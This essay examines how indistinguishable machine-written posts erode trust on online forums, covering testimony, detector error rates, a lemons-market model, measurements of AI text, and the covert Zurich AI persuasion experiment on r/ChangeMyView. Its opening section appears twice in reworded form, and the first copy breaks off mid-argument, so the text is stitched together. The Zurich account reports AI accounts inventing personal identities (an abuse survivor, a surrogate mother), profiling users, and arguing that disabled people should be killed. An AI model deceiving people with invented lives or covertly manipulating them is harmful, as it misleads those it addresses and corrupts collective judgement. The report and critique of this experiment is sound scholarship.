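# How online discourse degrades when machine-written posts are indistinguishable

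## What readers rely on when a stranger posts

An online forum is a website, such as Reddit, Hacker News or Stack Overflow, where people who are mostly strangers post messages and reply to one another. Some forums are deliberative, meaning that their members exchange reasons to reach better views or decisions. Even a forum about houseplants has some effect on collective epistemics, which is how well a group finds out what is true and corrects its errors.

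Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone has been able to publish a fluent post without writing it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting the next piece of text. A machine-written post is one whose wording an LLM produced, whether or not a person chose to publish it. An AI-assisted post is one that a person drafted and an LLM then edited, translated or extended.

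*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review covering text and images, found that people on average did not tell AI content from human content reliably better than chance. A long, unedited essay in a chatbot's default style is fairly easy to recognise, at least for someone who uses chatbots a lot, but three casual sentences are much harder.

### Why people believe strangers

Suppose someone asks a forum whether a cheap heat pump copes with a cold winter, and an unknown account answers that theirs ran fine at minus fifteen but the drain froze twice. The reader knows nothing about this account but will probably believe it. The reader assumes that a person spent a few minutes writing the post, that the other replies come from other people, and that a follow-up question about the drain would reach somebody who remembers it.

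Philosophers use the word "testimony" for believing something because somebody says so. Nearly everyone agrees that people could not manage without it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, cites David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists require hearers to have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that hearers have a presumptive right to believe a statement until they meet a defeater, which is a reason to think it false or unlikely. Critics of reductionism point out that a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer. Critics of non-reductionism argue that it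 seems gullible to believe a random blogger on an arbitrary website. A forum post falls somewhere between these two cases.

Machine-written posts cause trouble on both views. A reductionist reader of the heat pump post can rely only on generalisations about people, such as that those who describe a drain usually have one, and that few would spend ten minutes misleading a stranger about it. These generalisations do not cover machine-written text. A non-reductionist reader can trust the post without them, but knowing that many posts on the forum are machine-written is a plausible defeater, or reason to withhold that trust, and it applies to every unfamiliar account.

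The assumption that a person stands behind a post also matters because readers rely on that person to take responsibility for it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. He argues that someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits traces of people's testimony but is not a speaker who assumes responsibility for anything. That responsibility helps a forum correct its errors, because members who turn out to be wrong can retract, explain where they got the idea, or lose standing.

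### Four routes to degradation

The first way discourse degrades is that posting becomes easy while checking stays hard. Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates the Reddit community AskHistorians, describes the effect in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Reddit's voting system favours early posts, so a generated answer takes the space and attention while an expert is still writing a good one. AskHistorians had long removed quick, shallow answers for this reason. Its moderators used to spend their time judging expertise, and now they also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer. Fortune (2026) reports that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day. Models can help with checking facts on public record, which narrows the gap, but they can't help verify personal claims, such as whether somebody's drain froze.

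A long, well-organised answer also used to show that its writer had taken trouble, and readers could use that to decide what to read closely. This was always a rough guide, since it favoured people with a good education or a paid editor. Now that machines can write such answers, it can mislead readers. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* describes evaluators who often mistook generated documents for human ones and rated them as better written.

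An interested party can also make its campaign look like many independent voices. This practice, called astroturfing, is older than the internet, but it used to require either hired writers or copied text, and copied text is easy to find. A model can word the same opinion a hundred ways. Astroturfing makes a group's judgement less reliable. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and judge independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If one of them wrote all eleven replies, the majority is right only 60% of the time, but a reader who thinks the replies are independent will overestimate the evidence.

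Finally, people begin to suspect honest posters. Gilbert reports that members of AskHistorians increasingly accuse each other of being or using AI, and that the accused are often real people with expertise. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports a similar trend on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members guess whether images and other media are genuine. The odds that the community misjudged authentic items as AI grew by about 16% a month. The same may not hold for text, since people may doubt pictures more readily than prose. But labels can also make people distrust text. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins describes using a browser extension for a week that marked posts as human or AI-generated, and looking at the labels instead of reading the posts.

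### Two errors and a base rate

Readers, moderators and detectors (software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written) can make two kinds of mistake when they sort posts. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written posts they pass as human, and the false positive rate is the share of human posts they flag as machine-written. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a post protects honest writers but lets more machine-written posts through.

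The reliability of a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all posts in the forum that are machine-written. Suppose a moderator catches 80% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In a forum of 1,000 posts with a base rate of 5%, the moderator flags 40 of the 50 machine-written posts and 95 of the 950 human ones, so people wrote about 70% of the flagged posts. If the base rate is 40% and the moderator's error rates stay the same, the moderator flags 320 machine-written posts and 60 human ones, so only about 16% of the flags are wrong.

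### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof published a well-known model of what happens when people cannot tell good from bad. His example was used cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024), a paper on AI in entrepreneurship research, summarizes the argument. Buyers who know only that some of the cars are lemons will offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners who value their good cars above that price do not sell them. The average car on offer is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

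On a forum, attention takes the place of money. Say that readers' attention is worth 10 to a careful writer if readers take the post as human, and 2 if they take it as machine filler. Careful writing costs the writer 7. If readers cannot tell the posts apart and a share *p* of them is machine-written, readers give every post the average, and a careful post earns

10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*.

This makes up for a careful writer's effort of 7 as long as *p* is at most 3/8. Above that, careful writers stop posting, only filler remains, and attention falls to 2. Filler takes almost no effort to post, so people keep posting it even when attention is only 2.

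If all careful writers were identical, they would all leave at once when the reward for posting fell too low. Real writers differ, so the decline is more gradual. Suppose 80 careful writers form four groups of 20, which keep posting only if a careful post earns at least 5, 6, 7 and 8.5 respectively, and each writer posts once. If 30 machine-written posts are added, they make up 27% of the total and a careful post earns 7.8, so the 8.5 group leaves. The machine-written share then rises to 33% and the reward falls to 7.3, which is enough to keep the other three groups. If 45 machine-written posts are added instead, all 80 careful writers leave. The 8.5 group goes first, which raises the machine-written share to 43% and lowers the reward to 6.6, so the 7 group leaves too. The reward then falls to 5.8 and the 6 group leaves, which lowers it to 4.5, and the last group leaves.

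The *p* in the formula is the share of posts that readers believe are machine-written. In this model, a forum with no machine-written posts would still lose its careful writers if readers came to believe that more than 3/8 of posts were machine-written. This is a reason to take the false positive rate as seriously as the false negative rate.

The model leaves out a lot. Readers of a forum can check an argument before they reward it, whereas Akerlof's buyer learns about the car after paying. Accounts also have histories, so a member with six years of useful posts is not a stranger. But a history shows less than it used to about who wrote today's post, since the account's owner may have recently started pasting from a chatbot. Many people also write for reasons that have little to do with attention, such as liking the subject or wanting to help.

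The limited evidence available does not show forums breaking down. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities and ruled out a fall in posting of more than 3.4% in the first six months after the launch. But post counts cannot show whether the most careful members left. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) covers 995,629 LinkedIn posts, and the association it reports is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers punish machine text. However, readers may not notice machine text, or likes and comments may be a poor measure of whether a post was worth reading.

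Bookselling is a closer match to Akerlof's model. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detectors over 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books without AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI text had spread furthest, as the lemons model would predict. But books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, so buyers were not treating all books alike. The researchers attribute the change to scale rather than quality, because more books compete for the same few places at the top. This resembles a forum where quickly written posts crowd out slower answers more than one where trust has collapsed.

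### Does it matter who wrote an argument?

TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that when people read each other, they mostly want to engage with the thinking behind the words, much as they care about the intention behind an action as well as the action. TsviBT therefore rejects the idea that text "screens off" thought, which would mean that a reader gets the same thing from the same words whether a person or a program published them. If the thinking is missing, TsviBT argues, nobody should share the text as though someone had written it. The moderators of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, drew on the essay in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* to justify new rules on AI text, after admitting that they had enforced the old ones very inconsistently on established members.

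Whether it matters who wrote a post seems to depend on the kind of post. It doesn't matter for a proof that a computer can check, and it matters little for a bug fix that can be tested or a quotation with a page number. In these cases, knowing the author tells readers nothing they couldn't learn by checking, so they lose only the time that checking takes.

A report of personal experience is false if nobody had the experience. If nobody owned the heat pump that a post says ran fine at minus fifteen, the post is false, however plausible it sounds and even if such pumps do perform well at that temperature. Votes and reports of opinion are useful because they show how many people hold a view, so a hundred letters from one person show only one person's support.

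Most forum arguments fall in between, and here I think the reply is weaker than it looks.

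## What readers rely on when a stranger posts

Online forums such as Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Overflow are websites where people, most of whom have never met, post messages and reply to one another. Some forums are deliberative, meaning that their members exchange reasons to reach better views or decisions. Even a forum about houseplants has some effect on collective epistemics, which is how well a group finds out what is true and corrects its errors.

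Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone has been able to publish a fluent post without writing it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. A machine-written post is one that such a model worded, whether or not a person chose to publish it. An AI-assisted post is one that a person drafted and a model then edited, translated or extended.

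*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review covering text and images, found that people on average did not do reliably better than chance at telling AI content from human content. The difficulty varies, however. A long, unedited essay in a chatbot's default style is fairly easy to recognise, at least for someone who uses chatbots a lot, but three casual sentences are much harder.

### Why people believe strangers

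Suppose someone asks a forum whether a cheap heat pump can handle a cold winter, and an unknown account answers that theirs ran fine at minus fifteen but the drain froze twice. The reader knows nothing about this account but will probably believe it. In doing so, the reader assumes that a person wrote the post and spent a few minutes on it, that the other replies come from other people, and that a follow-up question about the drain would reach somebody who remembers it freezing.

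Philosophers call it testimony when someone believes something because another person says so. Nearly everyone agrees that people could not manage without it, and Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, cites David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists say the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists say the hearer has a right to believe the speaker unless there is a defeater, which is a reason to think the statement false or unlikely. Critics of reductionism give the example of a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel and seems entitled to believe the answer. Critics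 of non-reductionism reply that it seems gullible to believe a random blogger in the same way. A stranger's forum post falls somewhere between these two cases.

Machine-written posts are a problem for both views. A reductionist reader of the heat pump post can rely only on generalisations about people: those who describe their drains usually have drains, and few would spend ten minutes misleading a stranger about one. These generalisations do not cover machine-written text. A non-reductionist reader can trust the post without them, but knowing that many posts on the forum are machine-written is plausibly a defeater, a reason to withdraw that trust, and it applies to every unfamiliar account.

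The assumption that a person stands behind a post also matters because it implies that someone takes responsibility for what the post says. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, the philosopher Richard Moran separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. He argues that someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits traces of people's testimony but is not a speaker who assumes responsibility for anything. A forum corrects its errors partly through that responsibility, since members who turn out to be wrong can retract, explain where they got the idea, or lose standing.

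### Four routes to degradation

One route is that posting takes much less effort while checking still takes a lot of work. Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates the Reddit community AskHistorians, describes this in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Reddit's voting system favours early posts, and a good historical answer takes time to write, so a generated one takes the space and attention while the expert is still typing. AskHistorians had long removed quick, shallow answers for this reason. Its moderators used to judge expertise, and now they also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer. Fortune (2026) reports that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day. Models can narrow the gap by helping to check facts on public record, but they can't help check private events, such as whether somebody's drain froze.

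Readers also can no longer assume that the writer of a long, well-organised answer took trouble over it. They could once use that assumption to decide what to read closely, although it was always rough, since it favoured people with a good education or a paid editor. It can now mislead them. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* describes evaluators who often took generated documents for human ones and rated them as better.

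One actor can also pose as many. Astroturfing, which makes one interested party's campaign look like many independent voices, is older than the internet, but it used to require hired writers or copied text, which is easy to find. A model can word the same opinion a hundred ways. This makes a group's judgement less reliable. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If one such person wrote all eleven replies, the majority is right only 60% of the time, but the reader still gives it the weight of eleven opinions.

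Suspicion also spreads to honest people. Gilbert reports that members of AskHistorians increasingly accuse each other of being or using AI, and that the accused are often real people with expertise. Something similar has happened on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members guess whether images and other media are genuine. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), the odds that the community misjudged authentic items as AI grew by about 16% a month. People may doubt pictures more readily than prose, so this is only indirect evidence about posts. Labels on text can have the same effect. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins describes spending a week with a browser extension that marked posts as human or AI-generated, and looking at the labels instead of reading the posts.

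### Two errors and a base rate

A reader, a moderator or a detector (software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written) can misclassify posts in two ways. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written posts they mistake for human ones, and the false positive rate is the share of human posts they mistake for machine-written ones. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a post as machine-written protects honest writers but lets more machine-written posts through.

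The reliability of a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of the forum's posts that are machine-written. If a moderator catches 80% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, then in a forum of 1,000 posts with a base rate of 5%, the moderator flags 40 of the 50 machine-written posts and 95 of the 950 human ones, so about 70% of the flags are wrong. With a base rate of 40%, the same catch and error rates produce 320 correct flags and 60 wrong ones, so only about 16% are wrong.

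### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof published a well-known model of what happens when people cannot tell good from bad. His example was used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons" in American slang) and buyers do not. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024), a paper on AI in entrepreneurship research, explains the argument. Buyers who know only that some share of the cars are lemons offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners who value their good cars above that price do not sell. The average car on offer is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

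On a forum, attention takes the place of money. Say that readers' attention is worth 10 to a careful writer if readers take the post as human, and 2 if they take it as machine filler. Careful writing costs the writer 7. If readers cannot tell the posts apart and a share *p* of them is machine-written, readers give every post the average, and a careful post earns

10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*.

This makes up for the effort of 7 as long as *p* is at most 3/8. Above that, careful writers stop posting, only filler remains, and attention falls to 2. Filler continues even then because it takes almost no effort to post.

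If all writers are identical, the forum holds up until it suddenly collapses. Real writers differ. Suppose 80 careful writers form four groups of 20, whose costs are 5, 6, 7 and 8.5, and each writes one post. Add 30 machine-written posts. Now *p* is 27%, the reward for a careful post is 7.8, and the group with a cost of 8.5 gives up. That raises *p* to 33% and lowers the reward to 7.3, which is still enough for everyone else, so the forum settles there, having lost a quarter of its careful writers. With 15 more machine-written posts, 45 in total, the same group gives up, but now *p* rises to 43% and the reward drops to 6.6, so the writers with a cost of 7 leave as well. That lowers the reward to 5.8 and the next group leaves, which lowers it to 4.5, and the last careful writers leave too.

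The *p* in the formula is the share of posts that readers believe are machine-written. In this model, a forum with no machine-written posts would still lose its careful writers if readers came to believe that the share was more than 3/8. This is a reason to take false positives as seriously as false negatives.

However, the model leaves out a lot. Forum readers can check an argument before they reward it, whereas Akerlof's buyer learns the car's quality only after paying. Accounts also have histories, and a member with six years of useful posts is not a stranger. A history is weaker evidence than it used to be of who wrote today's post, though, because the member may have recently started pasting from a chatbot. Many people also write for reasons that have little to do with attention, such as liking the subject or wanting to help.

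The limited evidence does not show forums collapsing. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities and ruled out a fall in posting larger than 3.4% in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. But post counts cannot show whether the most careful members left. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) covers 995,629 LinkedIn posts, and the result in its title is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers punish machine text. It may only mean that readers do not notice machine text, or that likes and comments are a poor measure of whether a post was worth reading.

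Bookselling is a closer match to Akerlof's lemons model. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books on Amazon, none of which carried an AI disclosure. Books without AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI text had spread furthest, as the model predicts. But books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, so buyers were not treating all books alike. The researchers attribute the change to the number of books rather than their quality, because more books compete for the same few places at the top. The equivalent on a forum is closer to quick posts crowding out slowly written answers than to a collapse of trust.

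### Does it matter who wrote an argument?

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) argues that when people read each other, they mostly want to engage with the thinking behind the words, much as people care about the intention behind an action. TsviBT therefore rejects the idea that text "screens off" thought, meaning that a reader gets the same thing from the same words whether a person or a program wrote them. If the thinking is missing, TsviBT argues, nobody should share the text as though someone had written it. The moderators of LessWrong, a discussion forum, drew on the essay in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* to motivate new rules on AI text, and admitted that they had enforced the old ones very inconsistently on existing members.

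Whether readers need to know who wrote a post seems to depend on the kind of post. They don't need to know who wrote a proof that a computer can check. The same is nearly true of a bug fix that can be tested or a quotation with a page number. In these cases, knowing the author tells readers nothing they couldn't learn by checking, though checking takes time.

A report of personal experience depends on a real person having had the experience. If a post says the writer's heat pump ran fine at minus fifteen, but nobody owned the pump, the statement is false however well such pumps perform. Votes and reports of opinion also depend on real people, because their value lies in how many people hold the view, so a hundred eloquent letters of support from one person count as one.

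Most forum arguments fall in between, and there the reply is weaker than it looks. An argument about rent control depends on a dozen facts that few readers will look up, and on the writer having searched for facts that point the other way. If nobody searched, the argument can mislead even when every sentence is true. AI-assisted posts vary just as much in how far the people posting them vouch for the content. Someone who describes their own divorce in a second language and has a model correct the grammar still vouches for every word, while someone who types a title and publishes whatever comes back vouches for very little.

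Some philosophers doubt that a speaker's assurance gives the listener an extra reason to believe a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and an eavesdropper overhears. The eavesdropper seems exactly as justified as you are in believing it, although your friend assured only you. If so, the assurance adds nothing to the evidence that your friend is reliable, and a model with a good enough record might serve as well as a friend. But an unfamiliar account has no such record, and its readers don't know which model wrote the post or on whose instructions.

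### How much forum text is machine-written

Every current estimate of how much online text is machine-written relies on detectors, which makes the estimates uncertain. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of the web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found 10% among English pages sampled from the same archive a month earlier. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages, corrected for false positives and false negatives, and weighted their sample to match the whole archive, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. In their study, it also flagged about 1% of .com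 pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

For social sites, the broadest figures come from Pangram, the company that makes the detector. Users of its browser extension agreed to share results for about a million posts that they scrolled past between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share of posts that Pangram classed as fully machine-written:

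| Site | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X/Twitter | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

People who install an AI detector are probably not typical readers, and the sample excludes anything under 50 words. PPC Land reports that Pangram classed 11.6% of top-level Reddit posts as AI-written, but 98.1% of replies as human. It also notes that people seem to use AI more where they post under their real names, so a real name doesn't guarantee that the person wrote the post themselves.

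Other measurements of Reddit vary widely. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 communities from 2022 to 2024 and found machine text to be marginal, with monthly peaks of up to 9% in some communities. Discussion forums had the least, and r/politics peaked at 1.28%. These figures are deliberately low because they count only near-certain detections in comments of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words). nss magazine's *Is Reddit the last truly social space?* cites a much higher figure from the detection company Originality.ai, 14.7% of Reddit posts in 2025. The company's own growth rates imply that it flagged about 5% of posts in 2021, which suggests that a good part of the 14.7% is error.

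Gilbert gives a rough figure of 5% for Wikipedia. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf tested the stories that Hacker News members linked to in February 2026, but not their comments about them.

Machine-written comments are the hardest to detect everywhere. Ibrahim and Zaki had four models write replies to real Reddit posts, and replies from three of them scored almost the same as human ones on the main detector. A second detector caught replies from two of the four. The researchers therefore didn't estimate the overall share of machine-written text on Reddit. They estimated only that by 2024–25 the share of machine-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. They found no such rise in comments, where their detectors worked least well.

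## The covert AI experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted machine-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of about 3.8 million members, to test whether the comments could change people's minds. The researchers later disclosed a list of their accounts, so the comments can be identified without a detector.

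Members of r/ChangeMyView post opinions that they accept may be flawed, and every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. A poster who changes their view, even partly, gives a "delta" (∆) to the comment responsible. Persuasion researchers like the forum because its members publicly mark which arguments moved them. Its rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI text.

### How the researchers ran the experiment

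The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft they never published. A model first screened new posts and dropped any that required knowledge of events after December 2023, which the models would not have had. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and readability.

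GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the generic and personalised conditions. In the generic condition, they saw only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also used guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on comments that had earned deltas.

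The models wrote 16 drafts for each post. Another model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one was left. A researcher read the winning draft to make sure it was not harmful, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay centred on about 15 minutes.

### How persuasive the comments were

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. They compared the results with how often ordinary users' direct replies earned deltas. They also ranked each condition against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and against "experts", who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

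| Comments | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| Ordinary users' direct replies | 3% | 2–3% | | |

Personalisation made no detectable difference, since the rates of 17% and 18% are well within each other's confidence intervals. The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the others, but its drafts all came from one model while the others came from a mix of three, so the result doesn't show that imitating a forum's style weakens an argument.

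The gap between the models and the human baseline may partly reflect how the comments were selected. The baseline pools every direct reply by ordinary users, including hurried ones, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. A person who wrote 16 replies and posted only the strongest would presumably also beat the average. The percentile ranking partly addresses this problem, since it compares the AI accounts only with active users. One counting rule also favours the humans, because a human reply counts as successful if a delta appears anywhere in the discussion beneath it, even if a different comment earned it. The researchers report that the results held when they allowed for how soon each comment appeared.

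The deletions are a bigger worry, because they removed 55% of the posts after the AI comments had gone up. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would overstate how persuasive the models were. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 remaining posts produced around 70 deltas. Even if every deleted post counts as a failure, the rate is 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments over the whole run, or 7.7%.

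The comments were probably two to six times as persuasive as a typical member's reply. However, Alpert and Adams (2025) point out in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the researchers did not control for other bots on the forum, so some of the users whose minds changed may have been bots.

The result also comes from a forum where people ask for counter-arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't asked for it. The study recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. That moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and 40% of the group never encountered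 the subject. Another group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Unlike the posters on r/ChangeMyView, these users knew they were talking to a program. But r/ChangeMyView is closer to the open conversation, because its posters had already agreed to hear the other side. A machine-written comment in a forum about recipes or local news would probably change far fewer minds than the Zurich figures suggest.

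### Invented lives

Users award deltas to comments that persuade them, but a false comment can earn one as easily as a true one, and many of the experiment's comments described invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder describes another that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

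Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, which holds 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, with a median length of 226 words. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a language model label each comment to measure how common such claims were. The accounts claimed an identity of their own, such as a nationality, a profession or a past trauma, in 43% of the comments. They appealed to personal experience in 65% and cited outside authority, such as laws or research, in 75%. They claimed formal credentials in only 4%.

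Earlier research on the same forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI accounts relied on authority far more than people do, though the comparison is rough because the human comments came from different threads. They checked 100 identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. Their findings on reasoning biases are less convincing. They single out confirmation bias as especially common, but by their own count it appears in 24% of comments and ranks fifth of the eight biases they looked for.

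The archive does not record which condition each comment belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas. It is therefore unclear how much of the models' advantage came from lying, though it could be a good deal. A member who argues about surrogacy is mostly limited to what they have read or lived through. A model can claim to be a surrogate mother in one thread and something else in the next, and readers have no way to check.

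The researchers told the moderators that they had checked every comment for harm, but they evidently did not count a false account of sexual abuse as harmful. Their review also did not stop one of their AI accounts from arguing, as The Decoder reports, that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

### Disclosure and its aftermath

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They admitted breaking the forum's rule on AI text and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling people in advance would have made the study impossible. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers argued that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't suspect anyone of trying to persuade them, which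 is the situation a malicious campaign would exploit.

This is a serious argument, because trials in which participants consented, which the next section covers, do have this weakness. But it justifies only the decision not to tell the posters, and doesn't explain why the researchers didn't tell the moderators either. The moderators could have spoken for the community without spoiling the experiment, and they say they would have refused. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they say they gladly help researchers who approach them first.

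The moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They listed the 13 accounts that were still active and said the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. The moderators had already complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication. The ethics committee replied that it had formally warned the study's leader, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

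The university later said that its ethics committee, in its original review, had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. In the prompt for the model that profiled posters, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent. The profiling worried the canton's data protection commissioner, who told Swissinfo that it might have broken data protection law.

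Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised to the community and permanently stopped using the data.

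The damage to the forum is harder to determine. The announcement drew about 1,500 comments, many of them about trust. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined the forum after leaving most other social media, told Ho that he felt violated. Gilbert, the AskHistorians moderator, asked on Bluesky, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" She wondered whether the forum could still do its job if they didn't. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article said they change their mind online only when they sense a person on the other side, and expected to become unpersuadable if AI comments became common. Another replied that only the words matter, whoever wrote them.

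These reactions do not show whether members went on to post less or give fewer deltas. But the suspicion was out of proportion to the number of machine-written comments. By the researchers' count, their accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day on a forum that averaged about 7,000 posts a day, or roughly 0.2% of the total. In the lemons model, such suspicion alone can drive careful writers away.

### Did anyone notice?

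*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers took this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

Reddit's systems were better than its users at detecting the accounts. The researchers told the forum that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of their original 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding those accounts' posts from everyone else. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Reddit has not explained how, and it may have relied on the accounts' behavior rather than their writing. Alpert and Adams ask why the other 13 survived, and nobody has answered publicly. Those 13 posted for months, so the experiment continued, and the comments members saw came mainly from accounts that had passed Reddit's checks.

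The users' silence is weak evidence that they could not tell. The forum's rules seem to discourage members from accusing each other of being fake, since the CMV Mod Team had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop anyone from discussing the accounts in the comments under the announcement. The 1,532 archived comments were also spread over 1,515 threads, so someone following a discussion would normally have seen only one of them, and a single fluent 200-word comment is hard to distinguish from any other. Someone who read thirty comments in a row from one account's history might well have become suspicious.

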